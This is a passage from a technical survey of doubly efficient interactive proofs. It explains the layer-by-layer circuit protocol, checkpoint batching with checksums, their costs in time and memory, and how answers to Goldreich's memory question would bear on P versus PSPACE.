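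Matrix multiplication can be used to find triangles, which are cliques of size 3. To find a clique of size 6, we build a new graph with one vertex for every edge of the old one, and we join two vertices if the four endpoints of their edges form a clique. A triangle in the new graph then corresponds to a clique of size 6 in the old one. The same method works for any clique size t divisible by 3, using one vertex for each clique of size t/3. The new graph has up to n^(t/3) vertices, so if multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^ω steps, the search takes about n^(ωt/3).

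For years the best known upper bound on ω was about 2.37, and many theorists expected the true value to be 2. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4. On 24 November it proved that ω can't be smaller, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. The original proof of the upper bound did not construct the algorithm, but *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave an explicit one for matrices of whole numbers.

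Finding a clique by matrix multiplication therefore takes about n^(3t/4) steps at best, though other methods are faster. In early November, *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) still gave n^(ωt/3) as the fastest known time, but later that month Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Or Zamir published a faster algorithm in *The k-Clique hypothesis is dead, for good*. Brunner and colleagues note that this algorithm improves only a constant in the exponent when applied to the grid version of the problem.

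The table compares ways to find out whether the graph with 1,024 vertices has a clique of size 6, assuming a billion steps per second and ignoring constant factors. It leaves out Vassilevska Williams and Zamir's algorithm.

| Method | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list of six vertices | 2^60 | 36.5 years |
| Search with very little memory, n^5.97 | 2^59.7 | 30 years |
| Matrix multiplication with ω = 2.371 | 2^47.4 | 2.2 days |
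| Matrix multiplication with ω = 9/4 | 2^45 | 9.8 hours |
| Check the prover's claim with sum-check | 1.6 × 10^7 | 0.016 seconds |

The matrices here have up to 2^40 entries, which take about 137 gigabytes even at one bit each. The entry for very little memory comes from *Counting 6-Cliques in O(n^{5.97}) time and O(log n) space* (2026). OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the paper's main construction.

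The conjecture that 3-SUM takes close to n^2 steps is also false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) solves it in O(n^1.9992) steps. For a list of 2^20 numbers, the lower exponent saves about 1% of the steps.

The protocol for cliques still works, because its soundness doesn't depend on any problem being hard. The refutations affect only how much the verifier gains from having a prover, and that gain still looks large. Researchers in this area also assume that no single algorithm finds cliques of every size t in F(t) · n^c steps with the same exponent c. This assumption, called FPT ≠ W[1], was not among those refuted in 2026. The verifier in the sum-check protocol needs only about n^2 steps for every t, times a factor that depends on t and log n. If the assumption is true, no deterministic verifier can match that for all t without a prover.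 But after the autumn of 2026, there is less reason to trust a conjecture merely because it has resisted attack for decades. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) takes the refutations as a reason to look for lower bounds that need no hypothesis.

### Checking a circuit layer by layer

In most computations, each step uses the results of earlier ones, so a verifier can't check the last step without knowing whether the earlier ones were right. Goldwasser and colleagues' protocol deals with this by turning a claim about one layer of a circuit into a claim about the layer before it.

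The first step is to replace the logic gates with arithmetic. For bits x and y, AND is xy, NOT is 1 − x, and OR is x + y − xy. These formulas give an equivalent circuit in which every gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below, using constants where needed. Layer 0 contains the output, and layer D contains the input. If each layer has at most 2^k gates, k bits are enough to label each gate in a layer.

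Let V_i(g) be the value of gate g in layer i. Let add_i(g, a, b) be 1 if g adds the values of gates a and b in the next layer, and 0 otherwise, and define mult_i in the same way for multiplication. Then

V_i(g) = Σ over all a, b of [ add_i(g, a, b) · (V_{i+1}(a) + V_{i+1}(b)) + mult_i(g, a, b) · V_{i+1}(a) · V_{i+1}(b) ].

When g is the label of a gate, only one pair (a, b) contributes to this sum, and the formula just restates what the gate does. If we replace all these tables with their low-degree extensions, the formula also holds when g is any other point of the field. The right-hand side is a sum over 2k bits, so the prover can prove its value with sum-check.

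The full protocol goes like this:

1. The prover claims that the circuit outputs 1, which is a claim about the value of V_0 at one point.
2. The parties run sum-check on the formula above. At the end, the verifier has two random points a* and b* and needs to know V_{i+1} at both. It can't compute these values, so the prover states them. The verifier also needs add_i and mult_i at the random points, and it gets these from its knowledge of the wiring. It then checks that everything fits together.
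3. There are now two claims about layer i + 1. Carrying both forward would double the number of claims at each layer, so the verifier merges them. It considers the line through a* and b*, and the prover sends the polynomial that describes V_{i+1} along this line, which has degree at most k. The verifier checks that it gives the two stated values, picks a random point on the line, and keeps only the claim about that point.
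4. The parties repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer. At the input layer, the remaining claim is about the low-degree extension of the input, which the verifier can evaluate in one pass.

If the claim about one layer is false, the claim about the next layer is also false, except with small probability. A prover who lies about the output therefore almost certainly ends up with a false claim about the input, which the verifier can check against the input itself. The verifier never has to look at the value of any individual gate between the output and the input.

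The error bound follows from the one for sum-check. At each layer, sum-check involves 2k variables of degree at most 2 and contributes 4k/|F| to the error, and the line adds k/|F|. Over D layers the total is at most 5kD/|F|. For a circuit with k = 60 and D = 400 over the field with 2^61 − 1 elements, this is about 5 × 10^-14.

Each layer takes about 2k rounds, with a few field operations per round, and k is at most about log T if the circuit has about T gates. The verifier therefore takes n · polylog(n) time to read the input and D · polylog(T) time to check the layers. The protocol takes about D · log T rounds, and the prover runs in time polynomial in T.

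This assumes that the verifier can evaluate add_i and mult_i quickly. A circuit with 2^60 gates is far too large to read, so the verifier needs a shortcut. If the wiring is very regular, a short formula describes it. For example, in a circuit that adds n numbers in pairs, gate g takes its inputs from gates 2g and 2g + 1. In binary, the labels of those gates are g with an extra 0 or 1 at the end, and evaluating the formula for this pattern at any point over the field takes only about 2k multiplications.

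Goldwasser and colleagues require a weaker condition, log-space uniformity, which means that a machine with memory proportional to the logarithm of the circuit's size can write out the circuit's description. The values of add_i and mult_i that the verifier needs can then be computed with little memory. Such computations have shallow circuits with very regular wiring, so the prover can prove these values by running the same protocol on those circuits. If a circuit has no short description of this kind, the verifier must read all of its wiring, but it can do so before the input arrives. The gates must also have known formulas, which excludes a circuit that queries an oracle such as human judgement.

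### When the circuit is as deep as the computation is long

Goldreich states the theorem for circuits of depth n^(o(1)), which include all log-space uniform NC circuits. But the verifier's time stays near-linear for much deeper circuits, up to a depth D of about n, so the protocol also covers many computations that are not highly parallel.

Gaussian elimination is one of them. Suppose the prover claims that a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix of bits, again 2^20 bits in total, has determinant zero modulo 2. The usual algorithm clears one column at a time, and each column depends on the result of the previous one. But the work within a column can be done in parallel, by a circuit only a few dozen gates deep, so the whole circuit has a depth of some tens of thousands, well below 2^20. Checking the layers takes the verifier an amount of work comparable to reading the input, and the prover can use the textbook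 algorithm.

The verifier's work becomes a problem when most steps of the computation depend on the one before. The next table shows the verifier's work on the layers for circuits of different depths in the running example, where T = 2^60. It counts log T = 60 steps per layer and ignores constant factors.

| Depth D | Verifier's work on the layers | Time at a billion steps per second |
|---|---|---|
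| (log n)^2 = 400 | 24,000 | Less than 0.0001 seconds |
| n = 2^20 | 6.3 × 10^7 | 0.06 seconds |
| n^2 = 2^40 | 6.6 × 10^13 | 18 hours |
| T = 2^60 | 6.9 × 10^19 | 2,200 years |

An arbitrary program belongs in the last row, because a circuit that computes each configuration from the previous one needs at least one layer per step. For example, a program might repeatedly scramble a block of data, feeding each result into the next round. Unless the scrambling has some special structure, there is no obvious way to find the result of round one million without computing the earlier rounds. The circuit's depth is then about T, so the verifier needs about 2^60 steps even before the factor for each layer is included. With that factor, checking the proof takes about 60 times as long as running the program.

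A different circuit for the same problem might be shallower. If every problem in P had log-space uniform circuits of polynomial size and depth close to n, this protocol would give every problem in P a doubly efficient interactive proof. No one knows how to build such circuits for arbitrary programs or has proved that they don't exist.

A general method reduces depth but makes the circuit larger. It starts with a table showing, for every pair of configurations, whether the machine can get from one to the other in a single step. Combining the table with itself gives the pairs two steps apart, then four, then eight, and after 60 rounds it covers all 2^60 steps. Each round needs a depth of about S, so the total depth is about S · log T. However, the table has about 2^(2S) entries, and the prover has to compute them all. If the program uses only 60 bits of memory, that is 2^120 entries, or n^6,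 which is still polynomial. If it uses as much memory as the photograph, the number of entries has more than 600,000 digits. For programs with moderate memory, Reingold and colleagues avoid this table with a construction that uses the layer-by-layer protocol as a component.

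## Low-memory computations: checking cost that grows with space

A program that repeatedly scrambles a block of data can use very little memory even when its circuit is too deep for the layer-by-layer protocol. Suppose it reduces the photograph to a block of 900 bits and then scrambles that block until it has taken 2^60 steps. A configuration of this program, including its counters, takes only about 1,000 bits, so the prover can send the verifier quite a few of them. Three protocols, from 2016, 2025 and 2026, make use of this.

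### Splitting a computation at checkpoints

The original claim is that the program gets from its starting configuration to an accepting one in T steps. The prover runs the program, records λ − 1 equally spaced configurations, and sends these checkpoints to the verifier. This splits the original claim into λ smaller ones, each that the program gets from one checkpoint to the next in T/λ steps. With λ = 1,024 in the running example, each smaller claim covers 2^50 steps, which take 13 days to rerun.

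If the original claim is false, at least one of the new claims is false, because a deterministic program that starts correctly and takes only correct steps ends up in the correct configuration. But only one may be false, since a cheating prover can run the program honestly for 1,023 of the 1,024 segments and make up a jump in the remaining one. A verifier who reruns one random segment finds the jump with probability 1/1,024. To find it half the time, the verifier has to rerun half the segments, which takes 18 years. In general, finding the jump with probability p takes p · T steps, so the checkpoints don't save the verifier any time.

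The verifier could also pick one segment at random, ask for checkpoints within it, pick one of the smaller segments at random, and repeat. After six rounds, only a single step is left, which it can check instantly. But the chance that it picked the false claim every time is 1/1,024^6, or 2^-60.

The verifier therefore needs batching, which means checking all the claims together with much less work than checking them separately. Goldreich gives a reason to think this is possible. A machine that works through k claims one after another can reuse its memory, and needs only about log k extra bits to keep count. Goldreich puts the verifier's work in the classical protocol for PSPACE at about S^4, so for the whole batch it is about (S + log k)^4. With S = 1,000 and k = 1,024, checking all the claims takes about 4% more work than checking one. However, the honest prover in that protocol takes exponential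 time, and the difficulty is to batch claims similarly well with a polynomial-time prover.

Random sampling works when many claims are false. If 32 of the 1,024 claims are false, a sample of 160 includes at least one of them with probability above 99%. The batching protocols are therefore designed to turn one false claim into many errors.

### Using checksums to spread an error

A table has one row of evidence, such as a certificate, for each of k claims. The table is too long to send, so the prover sends a few checksums for each column instead.

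Suppose a column has the entries 3, 1, 4, 1, and all arithmetic is modulo 13. The prover sends the sum, which is 9, and a weighted sum in which the first entry counts once, the second twice and so on. The weighted sum is 21, or 8 modulo 13. Suppose a cheating prover then changes the third entry to 6. The sum becomes 11 and the weighted sum becomes 27, or 1 modulo 13. The sum has gone up by 2 and the weighted sum by 6, and 6/2 = 3, so the change must be in the third entry. If only one entry differs from the true column, these two checksums determine which one and its new value. Similarly, 2d checksums are enough to determine any d changes.

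The verifier can't do this calculation because it doesn't know the true column. But the checksums limit what the prover can do later, because at most one table that matches them differs from the true table in at most d rows. A cheating prover can either commit to that table or use one that is wrong in more than d rows, in which case a random sample of rows will probably expose it.

Goldreich explains how to use this when every true claim has exactly one valid certificate. The prover first rewrites each certificate as a probabilistically checkable proof, a longer text that a verifier can check by reading a few random bits. The protocol then has three steps:

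1. The prover writes the k texts one below the other and sends the checksums of every column.
2. The verifier picks a few columns, and the prover reveals them in full. The verifier checks that they match the checksums and that the revealed bits of every row pass the test.
3. The verifier picks about k/d rows at random, and the prover reveals them. The verifier checks that each one contains a valid certificate and agrees with the columns from step 2.

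If the prover has committed to a table close to the true one, the row for a false claim will probably fail the test in step 2. If the revealed columns are wrong in more than d places, step 3 will probably check one of the wrong rows. A wrong row can't contain a valid certificate, because the only valid one is in the true table. If claims could have several valid certificates, a cheating prover could replace many rows with other valid ones and still pass step 3.

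Let c be the length of each text. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the checksums take d · c bits, the columns take a few times k bits, and the rows take (k/d) · c bits. For k = 1,024 claims and d = 32, the total is 64c bits plus a few thousand, instead of 1,024c. The parties can reduce this further by running the same protocol on the sampled rows instead of revealing them.

### The 2016 protocol

A segment of 2^50 steps has no obvious short certificate. But if the parties already have an interactive proof for segments of that length, they can batch conversations instead of certificates, as Reingold and colleagues did in 2016. The parties hold k conversations at once, one for each claim. The verifier asks the same random question in all of them, and the prover replies with checksums of its k answers.

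This method needs an unambiguous interactive proof instead of unique certificates. In such a proof, at most one answer to each question leaves the prover with a good chance of convincing the verifier. Sum-check is unambiguous because a prover who sends any polynomial other than the prescribed one will almost certainly have to defend a false claim in the next round, even if the original claim was true.

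The construction starts with proofs about single steps. Batching k of them gives a proof for a computation of k steps, and batching k of those gives a proof for k^2 steps. With k = 1,024, six levels of batching are enough for 2^60 steps. If k is a small fixed power of n, a constant number of levels is enough for any polynomial T. This outline omits most of the full proof, which takes 70 pages.

For every constant δ > 0, every problem solvable in polynomial time with S bits of memory has an interactive proof with a constant number of rounds. The honest prover runs in polynomial time, and the verifier takes about n + S^2 · n^δ steps. The paper that proved this left the exponent of S unspecified, but its authors told Goldreich in 2017 that it was nearly 2. If S is somewhat below √n, the S^2 · n^δ term is smaller than n, so the verifier runs in near-linear time.

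Goldreich (2017) states the result for up to n^0.499 bits of memory in *Overview of the doubly-efficient interactive proof systems of RRR*. At that limit, S^2 is n^0.998, so δ can be at most 0.002. The number of rounds is constant but exponential in 1/δ, so it could have more than 200 digits. The proof system is therefore better suited to programs that use much less memory than √n.

In the running example, √n is 1,024 bits, so the theorem covers the program that scrambles a 900-bit block. It doesn't cover standard Gaussian elimination, which stores the whole matrix. The layer-by-layer protocol does, and neither theorem implies the other.

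### Checking conversations that nobody writes out

Two steps of the 2016 protocol are resource-intensive. First, when the prover reveals a column, it sends at least one bit for each of the k claims. Second, the process is repeated on the sampled rows, because by then the prover has seen all of the verifier's questions and could make up a convincing conversation for a false claim. An interactive proof is convincing only because the prover must answer each question before it learns the next one.

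Reingold and colleagues address this by restarting the conversations. For each round, the verifier keeps the questions up to that point and replaces the later ones with new random questions. If one of the prover's old answers was wrong, the prover now has to defend it against questions it couldn't foresee. But this turns a conversation of ℓ rounds into ℓ conversations, and in the 2016 protocol the transcript grows by a factor of ℓ with every repetition.

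Berger and colleagues reduced both overheads in 2025. Their prover uses the layer-by-layer protocol, without revealing any columns, to prove that the hidden conversations match the checksums and would all convince the verifier. This takes little work because a circuit can check k conversations side by side, with only about log k extra layers to combine the results. They also treat the restarted conversations as separate rows of the table and choose d large enough that the next sample cancels out the increase.

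To choose the sample, they use an interactive proof of proximity, which Guy Rothblum, Salil Vadhan and Avi Wigderson introduced in 2013. The prover claims that a long string has some property, and the verifier can look up entries of the string but has time to read only a few. The verifier accepts if the claim is true, and rejects with high probability if the string is far from having the property, meaning that more than d entries would have to change. There is no guarantee for strings that are only slightly wrong, since a verifier who reads few entries could easily miss a single error. In a 2020 protocol for properties that shallow circuits can check, the prover and verifier exchange about d bits, and the verifier reads about N/d entries of a string of length N. Berger and colleagues adapted this protocol to tables, where the distance is essentially the number of rows that would have to change.

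The protocol repeatedly folds the table in half. Suppose a table of 1,024 rows is at least 32 rows away from having the required property. The prover splits the claim about the table into one claim about the top half and one about the bottom half, and the verifier adds a random multiple of one half to the other, leaving 512 rows. If 16 errors in the top half lined up with 16 in the bottom half, only 16 of those rows would be wrong. The verifier therefore shuffles the bottom half before folding, so that most errors land in different places and about 32 of the 512 rows are wrong.

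After five folds, only 32 rows remain. Some errors have landed in the same row, but about 20 of the 32 rows are still wrong. The prover sends all 32 rows, and the verifier picks a few at random. Each row it picks is a combination of 32 original rows. The parties then only need to check those original rows and a condition the rows must satisfy.

These improvements allow longer computations. Each level of batching multiplies the number of rounds by a power of log n, and the message length by the current number of rounds and another power of log n. After L levels, the messages have grown by a factor of (log n)^(O(L^2)), which stays polynomial in n if L is at most about √(log n / log log n). Since each level can extend the computation by a polynomial factor, Berger and colleagues reach T = n^(O(√(log n / log log n))) with polynomial memory and a polynomial-time verifier. The 2016 protocol reached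 only n^((log n)^δ) for some small constant δ.

### Batching the checkpoints directly

Chen and colleagues simplified the construction in 2026 by storing configurations instead of conversations in the table. A deterministic program can pass through only one sequence of configurations from a given start, so the evidence is already unique, and the parties don't need unambiguous proofs or have to restart any conversations.

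Their protocol, Batch(T, k), checks k claims that each cover T steps. The table has one row for each claim, containing the starting configuration, the checkpoints after every T/λ steps, and the claimed final configuration. The protocol has four steps:

1. The prover sends the checksums of every column.
2. The parties run Batch(T/λ, kλ) on all the shorter claims in the table, each of which says that the program gets from one checkpoint to the next. The verifier hasn't seen the table, so it can't finish this check. Instead it ends up with a test that the table passes if all the shorter claims are true and almost certainly fails if any of them is false.
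3. The prover uses an interactive proof of proximity to show that the table matches the checksums and passes the test from step 2. The verifier is left with about k/d rows and a new test for them.
4. The parties run Batch(T, k/d) on the claims in those rows, and check along the way that the checkpoints in them pass the new test.

The protocol calls itself twice, once with shorter claims and once with fewer claims. When T is small enough, the layer-by-layer protocol checks all the claims at once, because the circuit for a short computation is shallow. When k is small, the prover sends the whole table openly, and the parties continue with the shorter claims. The protocol also starts this way, because there is only one claim at first.

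To see why a cheating prover fails, suppose that at least one of the k claims is false. Let the true table be the one that contains the checkpoints the program really reaches from each starting configuration, followed by the claimed final configurations. After step 1, there are two cases:

- Every table that matches the checksums differs from the true one in more than d rows. Then the true table is already far from what the prover has to show in step 3.
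- One table that matches the checksums differs from the true one in at most d rows. The checksums determine it uniquely, so the prover can't change it any more. It has the same starting and final configurations as the true table, which the verifier can check. Since one of the k claims is false, some row of this table must contain a jump that the program can't make. One of the shorter claims in step 2 is then false, so this table almost certainly fails the test.

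In the second case, the only nearby table that matches the checksums fails the test, so the true table is again more than d rows away from any table that meets both conditions. The interactive proof of proximity therefore almost certainly selects rows where the true table fails the new test. This reduces one false claim among k to a failed test on about k/d rows, and step 4 applies the same argument to this smaller batch. The prover must send its checksums before step 2, or it could choose a table that fits the verifier's random questions.

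### What the recursion costs

The verifier's total work depends on the number of calls. Suppose d = λ and T = λ^ρ. A call that shortens the claims divides T by λ and multiplies k by λ. A call that reduces the number of claims divides k by λ. Since k starts at 1 and can't drop below it, reductions of k can never outnumber reductions of T at any point in a chain of calls. With at most ρ of each, the number of complete chains is the ρth Catalan number, which is roughly 4^ρ divided by a power of ρ. For ρ = 3, the five chains are TTTKKK, TTKTKK, TTKKTK, TKTTKK and TKTKTK, where T is a call that shortens the claims and K is one that reduces their number.

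A small λ creates many levels and a huge number of calls, while a large λ increases the work in each call, since the checksums alone take about λ^2 · S bits. The next table shows the trade-off for T = 2^60, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The last column gives the total length of the checksums in units of S bits.

| Pieces per split, λ | Levels, ρ | Catalan number | λ^2 times the Catalan number |
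|---|---|---|---|
| 2^30 | 2 | 2 | 2.3 × 10^18 |
| 2^20 | 3 | 5 | 5.5 × 10^12 |
| 1,024 | 6 | 132 | 1.4 × 10^8 |
| 181 | 8 | 1,430 | 4.7 × 10^7 |
| 32 | 12 | 208,012 | 2.1 × 10^8 |
| 4 | 30 | 3.8 × 10^15 | 6.1 × 10^16 |

The best choice is near λ = 2^√(log T), which is about 215 for T = 2^60. Chen and colleagues summarise the verifier's time as a polynomial in S and 2^√(log T). The formal bound is 2^(O(√(log T))) · S^2, times smaller factors. Because of the constant hidden in the exponent, the first factor is some fixed power of 215 rather than 215 itself. The lowest total in the table is about 215^3.3.

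The published protocol has much larger constants. For T = 2^60, its formula sets λ to about 1,760, and the prover doesn't use checksums until a batch contains more than 10^14 claims. In the running example, the segments become short enough for the layer-by-layer protocol before any batch gets that large, so the prover would send about 2^54 configurations openly. At 1,000 bits each, the verifier would read more bits than the program has steps. The theorem describes how the verifier's work grows for very large inputs, and the savings in the table would need a version with far smaller constants.

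The limit of n^(O(log n)) steps also follows from this bound. If T = n^(log n), then √(log T) = log n, so 2^√(log T) = n, and the verifier's time is polynomial in n as long as the memory is also polynomial in n.

### The "rate-1" obstacle

The 2016 and 2025 protocols build a batch proof and then use it repeatedly as a black box, and it would be difficult to go beyond n^(O(log n)) steps with this approach. Suppose that proving k claims together takes r times as much communication as proving one. After L levels of batching, the communication has grown by a factor of r^L. If each level extends the computation by a factor of n, the computation has T = n^L steps. For any constant r above 1, r^L is polynomial in n only if L is at most a constant times log n.

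Longer computations would need a "rate-1" batch proof, in which r approaches 1 as the inputs grow. Proving a thousand claims would then have to take hardly more work than proving one, and even a factor of 2 would be too much. Chen and colleagues consider such a proof hard to construct. They see their direct protocol as a more promising starting point because it doesn't use a batch proof as a black box. But so far it also handles only computations of length up to n^(O(log n)), because the number of calls grows like 4^ρ.

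For problems in P, this obstacle doesn't matter. With T = n^3, three levels of this kind are enough, and even if each level multiplied the checking time by a power of log n, the total increase would be only a power of log n. A rate-1 batch proof would extend the known results to longer computations outside P, but it wouldn't help with polynomial-time programs that use a lot of memory.

### Larger memories

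Memory is the main limit for problems in P. In 2017 Goldreich asked whether the S^2 in the 2016 theorem could be replaced by S, which would give every problem solvable in polynomial time and linear memory a doubly efficient interactive proof. The next table compares the verifier's running time with S^2 and with S, leaving out the factor n^δ and the time to read the photograph.

| Memory S | Verifier's time with S^2 | Verifier's time with S |
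|---|---|---|
| 2^10 bits (128 bytes) | 0.001 seconds | Less than 0.00001 seconds |
| 2^15 bits (4 kilobytes) | 1.1 seconds | Less than 0.0001 seconds |
| 2^20 bits (128 kilobytes, the size of the photograph) | 18 minutes | 0.001 seconds |
| 2^25 bits (4 megabytes) | 13 days | 0.03 seconds |
| 2^30 bits (128 megabytes) | 36.5 years | 1.1 seconds |

In the last row, S^2 equals T, so checking the proof takes as long as running the program, even though 128 megabytes of memory is modest for a real computer.

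The problem still appears open. Berger and colleagues give a bound of S times an unspecified polynomial in n, which is too loose to settle it. Chen and colleagues' bound contains S^2. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results that OpenAI released in October, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, and none of their titles concerns this problem.

If S is at least n and the prover may take exponential time, the verifier in the best classical protocols needs only about S · log T steps. For the program with 2^20 bits of memory, the verifier would take about 0.06 seconds. The quadratic running time therefore comes from the known ways of making the prover efficient, not from interactive proofs in general.

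In Chen and colleagues' protocol, the length of the messages is proportional to S, and the S^2 term comes from the verifier's calculations. In step 3, the parties run many copies of the layer-by-layer protocol in parallel. The number of copies is proportional to the length of a row, which contains λ + 1 configurations. In each copy, the verifier has to process a description of the test, whose length is at least proportional to S because it includes the checksums. A way to process the description once for all the copies would remove one source of the S^2 term.

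The 2026 protocol also counts memory differently. Its configurations include the input, so S is always at least n, and the stated bound is never better than about n^2. For the program with 1,000 bits of memory, the 2016 theorem still gives the faster verifier. For polynomial-time programs with linear memory, both theorems give a verifier that takes not much more than n^2 steps. One exponent slightly above 2 therefore works for all of these programs, which partially answers the fixed-power version of the question. More generally, a verifier that takes n^c steps can handle memory up to about n^(c/2), but no fixed c is enough for all of P, because polynomial-time programs can use any polynomial amount of memory.

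Even a solution to Goldreich's problem would not cover programs that need far more than n bits of memory. In all three protocols, the prover sends some configurations in full, and the verifier has to read them. The column checksums reduce the number of rows the prover has to send, but not their length.

The prover could send a short fingerprint of each configuration instead. But there are more configurations than fingerprints, so some configurations share a fingerprint, and a prover with unlimited computing power can find them. It could then use the shared fingerprint to stand for either configuration. Cryptographic fingerprints make such pairs hard to find, but they give only computational soundness.

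For some programs, neither the layer-by-layer protocol nor the checkpoint protocols make checking faster than running the program. One example is a program that keeps a table of 2^30 bits and, at every step, uses the last value it read to decide which entry to read and change next. Each step depends on the one before, so checking the obvious circuit layer by layer would take 2,200 years. With checkpoints, the S^2 term alone comes to 36.5 years, which is as long as running the program.

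In ten years, researchers have raised the limit on T from n^((log n)^δ) to n^(O(log n)), but the memory limit for a near-linear verifier is still about √n. A program that runs for n^3 steps can use up to about n^3 bits of memory. In the running example, a verifier reading a billion bits per second would need 36.5 years to read one checkpoint of that size.

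## What either answer would prove about time and space

The checkpoint protocols slow down because the verifier has to read whole configurations. A cleverer protocol might avoid sending any, so this doesn't rule out doubly efficient proofs for programs that use a lot of memory. But Goldreich shows that any problem with a doubly efficient interactive proof can be solved by some algorithm in near-linear memory. A program that uses n^3 bits of memory can therefore have such a proof only if a different algorithm, perhaps a far slower one, solves the same problem with much less.

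Because of this limit, a positive answer would prove that P is smaller than PSPACE. A negative answer would prove that P is larger than both L and NC. Complexity theorists have tried to prove these statements for decades.

### From a fast verifier to an algorithm that needs little memory

Any problem with a doubly efficient interactive proof is in BPP, because a probabilistic polynomial-time machine can simulate both parties. Goldreich's theorem also limits the memory needed. A verifier that runs for V steps, where V is near-linear, tosses at most V coins and exchanges at most V bits with the prover, because it has to read or write each bit. Goldreich concludes that a machine with near-linear memory can solve the problem by emulating all possible conversations. The survey omits the memory calculation, which takes a short derivation.

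The machine explores the conversation as a game, as in the proof that IP lies in PSPACE. We can split all messages into single bits and assume for now that the verifier announces every coin toss, as it does in sum-check. The value of a position is the probability that the verifier will accept if the prover plays as well as possible from there. At the end, the value is 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects. Before that, it is the larger of the two possible next values if the prover moves, and their average if the verifier tosses a coin.

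The opening position has value 1 if the claim is true and at most 1/2 if it is false, so a machine that computes this value can tell true claims from false ones without a prover.

The earlier sum-check example, with arithmetic modulo 13 and a prover who claims 7 instead of 6, illustrates the calculation. The verifier picks one of 13 values in each of three rounds. Before the last pick, only one value would let a prover with a false claim succeed, so the prover's chance of success is 1/13. One round earlier, it is 1/13 + 12/13 · 1/13 = 25/169. At the start, it is 1/13 + 12/13 · 25/169 = 469/2,197, the same 21% as before.

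The machine can follow one conversation at a time instead of storing the whole game. At each position in that conversation, it stores the value of the first continuation while it computes the value of the second. This takes V bits for the current conversation and space for at most V values.

However, exact values get longer as the game goes on. In the example, the denominators are 13, 169 and 2,197. With V coin tosses, a value can need V bits, so storing V of them takes about V^2 bits, or roughly n^2, which would give a much weaker theorem.

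The machine can solve this by rounding each value to b binary digits, which changes the value by at most 2^-b. If two values are each off by at most e, their average and their maximum are also off by at most e, so old errors don't grow. Each level of the game adds only one new rounding error, and the total error is at most V · 2^-b, which is 1/8 when b = log V + 3. The machine then computes a value of at least 7/8 for a true claim and at most 5/8 for a false one, using only about V · log V bits.

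For the photograph and a verifier that takes n · (log n)^2 steps, V is about 420 million and b is 32. The rounded values fit into 1.7 gigabytes, while the exact ones could take 22 petabytes. Either way, the running time is far too long to be practical, because the machine may have to go through 2^V conversations, a number with 126 million digits.

Some verifiers keep their coins secret, like the one that shuffles a network and asks where it came from. For these, the machine tracks the share of all coin sequences that fit the conversation so far and lead to acceptance if the prover plays its best. Each coin sequence determines the verifier's next bit, so when the verifier moves, the machine adds the shares for the two possible bits. When the prover moves, it takes the larger share. At the end of a conversation, it tries every coin sequence and counts those that fit the conversation and lead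 to acceptance. Some shares are as small as 2^-V, so the machine stores each as a few leading digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. The rounding errors are then proportional to the values, and they still add up to only about an eighth.

The memory bound holds for any interactive proof with a near-linear verifier, even if the honest prover takes exponential time. If such slow provers were allowed, the fixed-power version of the question would become a question about memory alone. If every problem in P had a verifier that runs in n^c steps, about n^c bits of memory would be enough for all of P. Conversely, if n^c bits were enough, the classical protocol for PSPACE would give verifiers that take about n^(4c) steps.

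A recent result shows how far the bound might fall in the simplest case, where the verifier gets no help. *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (2026) simulates a multitape Turing machine that runs for t steps, tosses coins and has a small chance of error. The simulation tosses no coins and uses about t/√(log t) bits of memory. Saving a factor of √(log t) makes no difference to a near-linear bound. The simulation counts the accepting coin sequences exactly, and doing so in t^(1−ε) bits would refute a weakened form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If that hypothesis holds, saving a fixed power of t would take a different method.

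### If the answer is yes

If every problem in P has a doubly efficient interactive proof, then every problem in P can be solved with near-linear memory, and so with n^1.1 bits on all but the shortest inputs. This consequence made Vasudevan doubt a positive answer. By the space hierarchy theorem, some problems can be solved with n^2 bits of memory but not with n^1.1. Such a problem is in PSPACE and, if the assumption holds, not in P, so P ≠ PSPACE.

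The hierarchy theorem has a short proof by diagonalization. It uses a machine D that takes the text of a program M, runs M on that text within n^2 bits of memory, and gives the opposite answer. If M needs more memory or goes into a loop, D stops it and answers no. If some program solved the same problem as D with only n^1.1 bits, we could add unused lines to it until its text was long enough for D to have the memory to run it to the end. D would then give the opposite of the program's answer on the program's own text, so the program couldn't be solving the same problem as D.

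The same argument works for the fixed-power version. If every problem in P had a verifier that took n^100 steps, every problem in P could be solved with slightly more than n^100 bits of memory, so a problem that needs n^101 bits would lie outside P. A positive answer to any of the three versions would therefore prove P ≠ PSPACE. It would follow that no polynomial-time program can decide who wins from every position of Hex, because Stefan Reisch showed in 1981 that Hex is among the hardest problems in PSPACE.

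Theorists already know that P differs from SPACE(n^c) for every fixed c. If the two were equal, we could take a problem that needs n^(2c) bits of memory and pad its inputs to length n^2. The padded problem would be solvable with memory equal to the cth power of its input length, so it would be in P. The original problem would then also be in P, and so solvable with n^c bits, which contradicts the space hierarchy theorem. Nobody knows which of the two classes contains a problem that the other lacks. A positive answer would show that, for some c, SPACE(n^c) contains a problem outside P.

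A positive answer would prove P ≠ PSPACE, but not P ≠ NP. NP lies between P and PSPACE, so P ≠ PSPACE implies only that NP differs from at least one of them.

Since most theorists believe P ≠ PSPACE, this consequence isn't a reason to expect a negative answer. It does suggest that a positive answer would be hard to prove, though the proof would take an unusual form. Fortnow explains on Computational Complexity that a proof of P ≠ NP has to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights. A proof of a positive answer would instead construct a protocol for each H_k, and P ≠ PSPACE would then follow from the limit on memory and the hierarchy theorem.

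Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day in November 2026. As far as Aaronson could tell, both proofs first compress a computation in a highly nontrivial way and then diagonalize. Doubly efficient interactive proofs for all of P would similarly compress polynomial-time computations into near-linear memory. But the VP ≠ VNP proofs concern circuits that only add and multiply, which may be much weaker than ordinary programs, and they don't suggest a protocol for such interactive proofs.

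### If the answer is no

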